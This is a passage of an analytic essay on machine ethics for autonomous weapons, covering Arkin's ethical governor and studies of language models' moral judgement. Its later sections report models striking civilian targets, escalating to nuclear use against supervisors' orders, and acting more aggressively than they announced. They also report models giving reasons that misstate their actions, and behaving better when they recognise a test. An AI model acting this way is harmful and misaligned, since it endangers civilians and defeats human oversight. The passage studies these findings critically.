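The symbol ∅ is the null response, which means not firing. Prohibitions and obligations determine what belongs to E. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may or must shoot. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each rule has a description in words, a logical formula, and a marker showing whether it is active on the current mission.

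The governor considers an attack only if somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and only if there is a military need. It then asks four questions:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Would the attack break any active prohibition?
3. Does at least one active obligation require the attack?
4. Is there a weapon and a way of using it that keep civilian harm within the limit for this target?

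The robot fires only if the answer to the question about prohibitions is no and the other answers are all yes. This is stricter than the law, which generally lets soldiers attack a lawful target without requiring them to. How much stricter depends on the obligations it is given. If the rules of engagement require the robot to attack every enemy convoy, it will attack even a convoy that is going home.

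When the robot is not certain enough to shoot, it can try to find out more. Someone has to choose the required level of certainty and know what the figure means. The hypothetical system that flagged 95 per cent of roadside bomb-planters was wrong about more than seven in ten of the scenes it flagged. If engineers treated that 95 per cent as the robot's certainty about each target, a 90 per cent threshold would not protect the farmers.

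The procedure also covers people who surrender or are wounded. If a previously identified target can no longer fight, the program reclassifies him as a noncombatant and sends friendly forces a request to take him prisoner. The logic is sound, but the robot must first recognise from camera images that a man waving a shirt is surrendering.

### The funeral in the cemetery

In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft flies a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks if they are inside marked "kill zones". In one of these zones it finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. Arkin and his team had programmed the aircraft to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could stop it.

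The aircraft proposes an attack. One part of the governor turns the situation into a list of statements: the robot has identified the target, the target is a group of soldiers, it is inside a kill zone, and it is close to a cultural landmark. Another part compares this list with the active prohibitions. One of them has the logical form

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both statements are true, so the attack would break the rule. The governor blocks it and reports the reason to the planning software, which can inform the human commander. The aircraft then continues its mission.

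Arkin and colleagues modelled the scene loosely on a real event. The result is decent, but the rule that produces it has nothing to do with funerals. The rule would also protect soldiers cleaning their rifles among the graves, but not mourners in an open field, although some other rule or the estimate of civilian deaths might protect them.

Even the rule about landmarks contains judgements that people made beforehand. The written rule prohibits attacks on cultural property, but the formula prohibits attacks on anyone near cultural property, which is a much wider ban. Somebody also had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark and what distance counts as near.

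The simulation supplied the program with the facts that would be hardest to establish from a real aircraft. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots could tell combatants from civilians and state how certain they were, but acknowledged that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected robots eventually to do this better than people, because robots can carry more kinds of sensor, process data faster and combine many viewpoints at once. The funeral scenario shows that the program applies a rule correctly when the information it receives is true. If a real sensor failed to recognise one cemetery in ten, the program would permit attacks beside that cemetery even if its reasoning were flawless.

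Howard thinks that a drone of this design would not have fired at the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in October 2015. He may be right, if somebody had loaded the hospital's coordinates or the drone had recognised its markings. A clinic that had opened in a farmer's house the week before would have been much less safe. Critics say that machines cannot distinguish combatants from civilians. Howard replies that the difficulty varies with the task, and that a red cross painted on a roof is easy to recognise. This is true, but it supports using such weapons only for the easy tasks.

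### The taxi beside the convoy

Another simulation tested proportionality. The aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy violates no prohibition and fulfils an obligation.

The governor must now choose a weapon and a release point. It starts with the most effective weapon. It rejects every release point from which the blast would break a prohibition, for example by damaging the hospital, and looks for the remaining point that would do the least harm. If that harm is too great relative to the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon. In the simulation it chooses a 500-pound bomb and a release point that spares both buildings, though the people in the taxi may die.

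A table sets how much civilian harm the robot may cause, based on the target's importance, graded from 1 to 5. At level 1 the robot may attack only if it expects no civilian harm. At level 2 it may cause a low level of harm, at levels 3 and 4 a medium level, and at level 5 a high level. Arkin's team described these values as hypothetical, but any such table needs someone to grade the target and define "high". Unless "high" has an upper limit, a level 5 target justifies any number of civilian deaths, and the law contains no such exception. Biggar's objection that no fixed number of civilian lives could be right for every attack also applies to five fixed levels, though less strongly.

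The search also stops at the first weapon that passes. The aircraft was carrying missiles with a far smaller blast. In the team's invented figures, these had a 20 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 90 per cent for the bomb. A missile might have spared the people in the taxi. A conscientious commander would ask whether the better chance of success was worth the risk to them, and might fire a second missile after the first. The procedure never makes this comparison, because it moves to a less effective weapon only after rejecting a more effective one.

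### Guilt as a number

After a strike, the adaptor compares the harm that sensors and human observers report with the harm that the governor predicted. If the harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, or if an operator criticises the robot, a variable called "guilt" goes up. Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

guilt = a(β − θ)

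The quantity β measures how bad the event was. It adds weighted terms for friendly casualties, for civilian casualties, and for civilian casualties and damage beyond what the target's importance allowed. This sum is adjusted for what the operator says. The robot's own threshold for guilt is θ. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller on more important missions.

Suppose a strike unexpectedly kills two civilians, with β at 50 and θ at 10. Guilt rises by 30 on an ordinary mission, where a is 0.75, and by 10 on a vital one, where a is 0.25. During a mission, guilt can only increase. As it grows, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first, and once the total passes a maximum, it may not fire at all until people have reviewed what happened. If the maximum is 100, the robot has to stop after four such strikes and eight deaths on the ordinary mission, but after eleven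 strikes and 22 deaths on the vital one.

These figures are invented, and Arkin and colleagues chose the prototype's weights arbitrarily to demonstrate the mechanism. The dependence on the mission's importance, however, is part of the design, and it is hard to defend as a feature of guilt. A mission's importance might justify a strike that risks two lives, but it does not make a robot's predictions more reliable after they have turned out wrong.

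The adaptor also depends on someone noticing the harm. In one simulation, a robot helicopter drops a bomb after predicting no civilian casualties, and ground troops then find that the bomb has killed two. Without troops nearby, the robot might have recorded only the damaged building it could see.

Arkin and colleagues say that the robot does not feel guilt as a person might. A functionalist could overlook the missing feeling, but would still expect guilt to do more than switch off weapons. A guilty pilot may go over what he did, try to make amends and treat other people differently. He may also feel guilty about deaths he foresaw, whereas the robot's own assessment would not raise its guilt if the people in the taxi died exactly as the governor had predicted. The mechanism is more like a circuit breaker than like remorse, but it can still be useful because it can switch off weapons before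 anyone has found out what went wrong.

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to give robots compassion, empathy and remorse, particularly those that look after children or old people. For war, he and his colleagues argue that a robot shows compassion just by keeping strictly to the law, because the law already protects civilians and the wounded. But the law would have let Orwell shoot the man who was holding up his trousers, and the governor has no rule for sparing him.

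### The human override

The responsibility advisor is meant to make sure that a person is answerable for what the robot does. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that advises people before a mission begins. This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that an officer could accept responsibility in advance. The advisor improves on a bare promise because it is meant to show the officer what she is accepting. But her acceptance is only as well informed as the advice, which cannot include mistakes that nobody has foreseen.

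People can also overrule the machine. Arkin and colleagues suggest that operators might lift the adaptor's restrictions if they explicitly took responsibility and submitted to an outside review. Changing the stored laws of war would require two keys, as launching a nuclear missile does. Howard says a human could order the robot to fire even after it had refused, but that the robot would first warn that person that they might be committing a war crime.

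So a design meant to correct soldiers' failings gives soldiers the final decision. This makes sense while sensors remain unreliable, because an operator may know that the map is out of date. But an operator who wants revenge can use the same override to kill people in an attack the governor would have blocked. The warning might make him reconsider. If it did not, a record of it would at least make it hard for him to claim ignorance.

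Arkin's robot would be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. But it would not believe, even in a functional sense, that attacking hospitals is wrong, since someone could make it stop taking hospitals into account by changing one marker from "active" to "inactive". The simulations did not test its sensors or its behaviour against an enemy trying to deceive it. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the system.

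### Networks that classify moral cases

Howard would supplement Arkin's rules with learned habits. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, he and Muntean credit the idea of learning moral patterns from data to several earlier writers, especially the philosopher Marcello Guarini. In 2006 Guarini published work on neural networks that classify and reclassify moral cases involving killing, and on what such networks mean for particularism.

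Training of this kind normally starts with cases that people have already judged. The network receives a description, such as killing a stranger for money or killing an attacker in self-defence, and outputs a verdict. Whenever its verdict differs from people's, the training program slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections. Once the verdicts match, researchers test the network on new cases.

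A network that passed this test would be a counterexample to Purves and his co-authors' premise that machines need written rules, but it would not support the particularists' claim that right acts share no pattern. If ten yes-or-no facts described each case, there would be only 1,024 possible cases, and a researcher could list the network's verdict on every one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect the list to contain a pattern.

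It seems harder to do without principles when someone changes her mind. Suppose an officer has always thought it acceptable to shoot a fleeing enemy, and then decides that one such shooting was wrong because the man had thrown away his rifle. She has to work out which of her other verdicts to revise. The principle that it is wrong to kill people who can no longer fight would help her, because it also covers a man who has raised his hands after his rifle jammed. An engineer could correct the verdict on this one case and retrain a network, but the network might then classify shooting anyone who runs away as wrong, or only shooting people who throw away their rifles. The engineer would need something like the officer's principle to judge which change was right.

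A network that receives descriptions in words also has much of the situation interpreted for it. "Killing in self-defence" already specifies who attacked whom and why. A drone above the road has only an image of two people with tools, and whoever described that image as "planting a bomb" would already have made the most important judgement. High marks on verbal cases would therefore be evidence about one part of moral competence, but no evidence that a weapon could distinguish farmers from bombers.

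### Howard and Muntean's evolving networks

Howard and Muntean call their learning machine an "artificial autonomous moral agent". It sorts people's behaviour into moral categories, whereas designs such as Arkin's concentrate on whether a particular action is permissible.

Howard and Muntean combine neural networks with evolutionary computation. An evolutionary search starts with a population of slightly different candidates and scores each on how well it performs a task. It replaces the worst with altered copies or mixtures of the best, and after many rounds the scores usually improve. Howard and Muntean also briefly assess extending their model to NEAT, a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen developed. NEAT changes the structure of a network as well as the strengths of its connections. It begins with very simple networks and adds to them when this improves the score, so the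 designer does not have to decide in advance how complicated the network should be.

Howard and Muntean's example comes from Garrett Hardin's "lifeboat ethics". In 1974 Hardin compared rich countries to a lifeboat carrying fifty people, with room for ten more, while a hundred others swim nearby. Those on board must decide whom to rescue, if anyone. This is a real moral problem with few relevant facts, so it suits a small model. War is different partly because the facts are in doubt. People in a lifeboat know that the swimmers are drowning, but the officer watching the road does not know what the two people are doing.

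Designers influence such a system mainly through how they score the networks. If they reward agreement with past human decisions, the search will preserve people's prejudices, such as a crew's habit of rescuing its own countrymen first. Designers who score networks by the number of survivors have already chosen a moral theory.

Howard and Muntean claim only that their model reaches "a certain level of autonomy and complexity". The model illustrates how learning could replace written rules in a simple setting. It is weaker evidence of agency, because it classifies other people's conduct, and a system could do that well without acting well itself. To test the model's own dispositions, researchers would have to let it act and see whether its conduct matched the categories it had learned.

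### Stenseke's virtuous agents

Jakob Stenseke placed virtuous agents in a simulated tragedy of the commons, where each individual gains by taking more of a shared resource but everyone suffers if they all do so. The agents have dispositions that play the role of virtues and change with experience. Stenseke also gave them an overall goal that represents flourishing, and feedback about that goal shapes what they learn. In this way, the agents learned to deal with problems of cooperation.

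This is closer to Aristotle's idea of virtue than a list of rules is, because an agent's past conduct affects what it is disposed to do next. A functionalist can also study how such an agent's dispositions interact, which is impossible with a program that only labels cases. But cooperation is the part of morality in which good conduct is most likely to benefit the agent. Like Danielson's rational agents, these agents have no obvious reason to spare a wounded enemy who can offer nothing in return. A designer could reward mercy directly, but even if the agents then stayed merciful without the reward, the result would concern a small artificial world in which the designer decides what there is for the agents to notice.

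### Prediction and justification

Howard replied to Arkin's objection to learned systems by arguing that people are also unpredictable and rationalise their decisions afterwards. Howard reports that Arkin regards the ability to justify decisions as the minimum anyone should demand of a moral machine. He adds that engineers are already developing methods to extract rules from trained networks, and that these methods could produce the same kind of rationalisations.

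These methods may address the complaint about justification but not the one about prediction. When Arkin's governor blocks the attack on the funeral, it reports which rule prohibited the attack. Without that rule the governor might have allowed it, so the report identifies a cause and helps people predict what the governor will do at another cemetery. A rule that engineers extract from a network only approximates what the network does. If the rule agreed with the network in 98 out of 100 test scenes, it would be a useful summary, but the wrongful strike that investigators want to understand might resemble the two scenes where they disagreed.

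However, the governor is less transparent than it seems. Its rules depend on the robot having already identified the target, and a modern weapon would probably do that with a neural network that recognises images. After a strike on two farmers, the report might show that the governor permitted the attack because the network had classified them as enemy fighters, but the rules would not explain why the network had done so. Arkin's objection to learning therefore applies to his own robot at the point where mistakes are most likely.

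A cautious way to combine rules with learned habits would be to let the weapon fire only if both parts approved the strike. If each part allowed one in ten unlawful strikes, and their mistakes were independent, the combination would allow only one in a hundred. But both parts would rely on the same camera, which could lead them both to mistake a spade for a rifle. If they always made the same mistakes, the combination would be no safer than either part alone. Testers would need to measure how often both parts failed on the same scenes.

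### ASIMOV's attempt to measure readiness

The American military research agency DARPA has since looked for ways to test such machines. Its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is for that use. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values down systematically and to supply methods for evaluating and quantifying them, along with a prototype evaluation system.

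DARPA (2024) announced in December 2024 that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach, including one to a company called COVAR. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the intended framework to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to rate how close an invention is to practical use. He describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme in two phases, so if work began with the December announcement, it would end around the end of 2026. DARPA's descriptions of its aims and contracts indicate what it wants to measure, but they are not evidence that any weapon has passed a test.

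Measuring difficulty separately is sensible. A system that makes no mistakes when it attacks tanks in an empty desert has not shown it could judge the two people beside the road. Howard makes a similar point about Britain's Brimstone missile, which in its autonomous mode needs only to tell one kind of vehicle from another within a set area. An autonomous sentry at a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions. A readiness score for either system would be misleading if it did not state the task.

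Ethical difficulty is harder to quantify. Testers could ask a hundred officers what they would do in each case and rate a case as harder the more the officers disagreed. But the hardest cases would then have no agreed answer to mark against, and, as with Brophy's panels, agreement might only reflect a shared prejudice. Testers could instead count the facts that a good decision requires and how many of them a sensor could detect. That would show why the roadside is difficult for a drone, but not why proportionality is difficult for a commander who knows all the facts.

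The seven approaches could help with this. If they rank the same systems in much the same order, that is some reason to think they are measuring something real. If the rankings conflict, an army would have to decide which method matters for its mission. The programme's name refers to "military operational values". A benchmark based on those values could show how closely a weapon's conduct conforms to them, but this is evidence of competence only to the extent that the values are sound. A high score would not settle whether the weapon was a moral agent, and an officer would still have to decide whether the situation at hand was enough like the test.

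## Experiments on the moral judgement of language models

Nobody designed large language models to reason about morality, as Arkin designed his governor to do, but they will answer almost any moral question. A language model starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text, including novels, sermons, court judgments, military manuals and online arguments. To predict this text well, the network must learn which acts people condemn and how they argue about them. Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

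Suppose somebody asks a model whether a drone may fire on two people digging beside a road. The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, based on the question, any earlier instructions and what it has already written. With different instructions, the same model can answer like a pacifist or like an artillery officer. A sound answer may come from something like a grasp of the rule of distinction or from the many similar passages that other people wrote, and one answer is not enough to tell which.

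### Learning from a crowd

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021; journal version 2025), Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi directly on 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from existing collections and were supplied by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that many of these judgements are not moral ones. Delphi responded "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which put medical advice and a religious prohibition in the same category as cruelty. On Jackson and Pettit's theory this is a serious fault, because it obscures the links between "wrong" and other moral words, such as "blame". Someone who drinks soy milk despite her allergy has been careless, but nobody else has a complaint against her. *A Word on Machine Ethics* also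 asks how anyone could show that the sample represents the situations that call for moral judgement. A sample of everyday situations probably includes few decisions about whom to shoot.

### People's ratings of moral advice

Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes if people cannot tell its moral discourse from a human's. In a comparative version, the machine passes if people judge its answers at least as moral as a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4, then a leading model, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*.

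Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a philosophy undergraduate the other, and the researchers had picked the best of 68 students' answers. Participants who did not know that a machine was involved rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair. They also agreed more with GPT-4's passages and thought the author a better person, but saw no significant difference in compassion, bias or emotion. After learning that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 80 per cent of participants identified the right one more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the test of whether its moral reasoning was rated as highly as a human's, but failed the test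 of whether people could tell the two apart. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they seemed too good.

Participants' preference for GPT-4's passages was consistent but modest. The median overall score was −1.4 on a scale from −10 (always preferred GPT-4) to +10 (always preferred the student), so a typical participant chose GPT-4's passage only one or two more times than the student's. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324, and about 70 per cent of participants mentioned length or word choice as a difference. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. Hardly anyone disputes that acts like armed robbery are wrong, so in those cases participants were mostly comparing explanations of a verdict they already held.

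Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, chose a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American reports that the preprint claimed language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title claims only "perceived" expertise, which is all that such ratings can measure. A person who does not know how to resolve a dilemma can still say which of two answers is clearer and kinder, but cannot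 independently check which is right.

### Competence as more than plausible answers

In 2026, Haas and colleagues set out in *Nature* how researchers might test language models for more than plausible answers. They use Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language (competence) and using it on particular occasions (performance). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that moral performance is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. This standard is stricter than the competence question about weapons, which does not concern reasons. But the two are connected. Haas and colleagues write that moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", as quoted by UAB, the American university where one of the co-authors works.

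Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence:

- **Facsimile:** a model may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.
- **Multidimensionality:** moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, mixed with others that are irrelevant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some of the considerations are not moral ones. The date of a farmer's turn at the canal is an example.
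- **Pluralism:** a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and may have no settled one of its own.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, found that earlier tests mainly checked whether a model's verdicts matched people's. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that the test cases usually pointed out the morally important features, and that testers seldom checked whether a model could recognise when it needed more information. For example, the description "two people are digging an irrigation ditch at night" already gives the model the most important fact, the purpose of the digging. They propose scoring five abilities separately: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, saying what reasons they provide, combining them into a judgement, and noticing what information is missing. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*,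 likewise built a test of how models reason as well as what they conclude.

*Position* (2026) distinguishes the values a model expresses from the norms that turn values into decisions. Most research has compared models' values with people's, but in war the norms are at least as important. Two models might value civilian lives equally, while only one applies the norm that a farmer does not become a lawful target by standing near a road that convoys use.

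*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that papers reporting poor performance on these stricter tests have overstated their results, because open-ended questions do not draw out everything a model could contribute. Graders often use rubrics, which list the considerations that a good analysis of a case should mention. When leading models were asked to write such rubrics themselves, they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written ones.

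That result is impressive, and it makes it hard to argue that models simply miss what matters in a written case. But a commander cannot learn from the average which considerations the models left out. If a rubric for the roadside case had ten items and a model missed only the channel leading to the field, it would score 90 per cent and might still recommend killing two farmers.

### Whether verdicts stay the same

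A model with stable commitments should not change its verdict when only the wording of a question changes. In 2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reported that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five when the same question was worded differently. The researchers then gave 1,851 Americans one piece of advice each. They analysed the answers of the 767 who correctly identified the adviser and the advice, and found that the advice had influenced their judgements. An officer who consulted such a model might therefore become more confident in a view that a differently worded question would have reversed.

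*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies a test of transitivity. Suppose a model puts sparing civilians above protecting its own side's soldiers, and protecting soldiers above completing the mission. If it then puts completing the mission above sparing civilians, its preferences run in a circle and no ranking lies behind them. Models do not always give the same answer, so one can state the condition for any values A, B and C in terms of probabilities:

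if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ ½

Passing the consistency test means little when there are few values. Three values give three pairs and eight possible sets of preferences. Only two of these sets are circular, so a program that chose at random would pass three times in four. With five values, only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets form a consistent ranking, so the same program would pass about 12 per cent of the time. A model could also pass with a bad ranking, such as one that always put the mission above civilians.

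The language of a question is another detail that should make no difference. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages. Two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and each round they choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Only the model's country has nuclear weapons, and launching wins the game. The researchers fixed the earlier rounds, so any difference in the final decision came from the language. The paper's full title suggests that models are less likely to recommend a launch when asked in Japanese.

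The order of the possible answers should not affect a model's choice. Testers can shuffle the answers so that they don't mistake a tendency to choose the first one for a moral preference.

People also respond inconsistently to trolley problems, and they are still considered moral agents. In a weapon, inconsistency matters mainly because it makes test results less reliable. If the language of an intelligence report can change a decision, an army cannot fully rely on tests in English to predict how its system will treat reports in Arabic.

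### Tests on the law of armed conflict

Models are good at refusing plainly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of humanitarian law, such as targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most models refused over 90 per cent of them, and the best, including GPT-4o, refused over 98 per cent. Some explained which rule the request would break, while others only declined. However, the violations were explicit in these prompts, whereas an officer who asks for help with killing two people who are digging does not usually say that they are farmers.

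*ARMOR 2025* (2026) is one of two later benchmarks that use material closer to military work. It tested 21 models on 519 prompts and found systematic failures and large differences between models. It draws on the American law-of-war rules, rules of engagement and Joint Ethics Regulation. Because that regulation also covers matters such as gifts and conflicts of interest, anyone using a good overall score as evidence about targeting would first need to break it down.

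*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for legal compliance, at 92 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on portable equipment, scored 31 per cent. Of the violations, 38 per cent involved disproportionate force, 27 per cent protected sites and 19 per cent indiscriminate attacks on civilians. The strongest models mostly avoided flagrant violations but sometimes misjudged proportionality when several military aims competed. Small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protected status. This is a problem for drone designers, because a drone that has lost its link to headquarters can use only a model that fits on board.

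The commercial models also refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict. A refusal does not show good judgement, because the model has not identified which attacks are unlawful. A refusal also does not help an officer who wants to know whether a planned strike is lawful.

Drinkall (2025) studied the choices models make over a series of decisions in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acted as agents in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall also measured the civilian casualties that the models' choices would risk, and the average value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

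GPT-4o refused nearly every request to help with a war crime in one experiment and chose civilian targets in another. The increase over time is another reason not to rely on single questions, because a model that rejects a strike on the first day of a crisis may accept it after several days of fighting. Drinkall does not claim that there was always one correct choice, or that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. But the results do show that choosing one model over another is partly a choice about how many civilians to endanger.

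### Escalation in wargames

In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, language models acted as national leaders who could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model worked out the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally made a sudden violent or nuclear move. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger.

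In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 longer games, against each other and against copies of themselves, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options, described only in words, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

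| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models reached all-out war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. When a deadline made defeat final, its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident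 about every pattern, and that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the story because they belonged to particular scenarios. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The game's rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough territory won. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Eight options were concessions, ranging from minor ones to surrender, and no model chose any of them. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The rules explain part of it, since conceding could only lose territory, though a leader who cared about the people living there might have conceded anyway.

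The instructions may have encouraged aggression too. They described one leader as dramatic and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is good evidence that the roles do not explain the differences between models, but weaker evidence about what the models had in common, because every game took place in the same sort of story, and people who play strategy games also launch missiles they would never launch in real life.

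Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily because they do not feel the horror that restrains people. This explanation would probably appeal to Véliz, but a general lack of feeling cannot explain why restraint varied between models and circumstances. GPT-5.2 presumably felt no more than the others, yet when it played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne hypothesises that human feedback trained GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation up to a threshold, which a deadline could push it past. He cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records.

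Moral language in prompts also affects how much models escalate in games. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) ran a game about sovereignty over Greenland with eight models. All eight escalated more after prompts that emphasised coercion, and prompts that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. The measure includes harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as well as military moves, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more violence. An army could use prompts about norms to make a model more cautious, but an impatient commander could just as easily use prompts about coercion to make it escalate more.

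All these games concern governments, and they leave out most of what makes the roadside case difficult. The players receive a written account of events, so they do not have to work out from a blurred image what two people are doing. The games are evidence of how a model pursues a goal under pressure, but they do not test whether it can recognise a farmer.

### Whether the stated reasons did the work

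Payne's models had to write an assessment and forecast before choosing an action, and the program gave them this text when they chose. Payne takes several patterns as evidence that the reasoning mattered. For example, Claude wrote of stopping short of all-out war and always did. But GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its restraint was losing it the game, and stayed restrained. Claude once wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn.

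Writing the reasons first rules out one kind of rationalisation, in which a model explains a choice it has already announced, but it does not prove that the reasons influenced the choice. Researchers could test this by editing the reasons. If they replaced "the rival is about to strike" with "the rival is withdrawing", left everything else alone and got the same action, that assessment would have had no influence on the choice.

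A model can also justify an action by citing restrictions that have no effect on it. GPT-5.2 described one set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and said it was avoiding population centres. The game let it choose only a level of escalation, so these limits existed only in its explanation. On that occasion the accident rule turned the choice into all-out war. A commander who read the explanation might have thought the model had applied the rule of distinction, although the action he was approving did not distinguish between military and civilian targets.

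Announced intentions were an even poorer guide than explanations. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and at high levels 60 per cent were. These results show that a model can be truthful in minor matters and misleading when more is at stake, and that a short test would find only the truthful behaviour. They are not evidence that Claude would deceive its own commander, because Payne allowed deception and human leaders bluff too.

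### From answers to conduct

Answering a question about a war crime differs from acting because the question directs attention to the crime, while an agent with a goal has to notice for itself that one of its options is a crime. For example, the oranium researchers found that several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. The models may have been right to treat a game as harmless. If so, their refusals depended on how somebody had labelled the situation, and an enemy or a careless officer can change that label.

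Agents have also misbehaved outside games, and in 2026 some went beyond what their developers had authorised. Developers can bring a model's conduct closer to its answers by training it on whole tasks instead of single answers. However, a model may still recognise a test and behave better in it than it otherwise would. Neither a bad result in a game nor a good result in an examination therefore reliably predicts what a model would do with a real weapon.

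### What a functionalist may infer

For a functionalist, a language model that picks out the relevant considerations in unfamiliar cases, weighs them sensibly and draws the right conclusions has many of the abilities that make up what Jackson and Pettit call an intellectual moral belief. Functionalists therefore need not dismiss good answers as mimicry just because a model produced them. The results on rubrics are reasonable evidence that models have the first of these abilities, and evidence against the view that they only repeat verdicts they have read.

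There is much less evidence that models hold moral beliefs in the fuller sense, as dispositions that also guide what they want and do. A belief that attacking civilians is wrong should guide the believer whether the question is in English or Japanese, and whether the task is giving advice or choosing targets. But not every change in behaviour counts against the belief. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline fits the belief, held by some human strategists, that using nuclear weapons is very bad but final defeat is worse. Its conduct changed when the stakes did, which could reflect real priorities, even if they are open to criticism. A verdict that changes with the language of the question is harder to explain this way.

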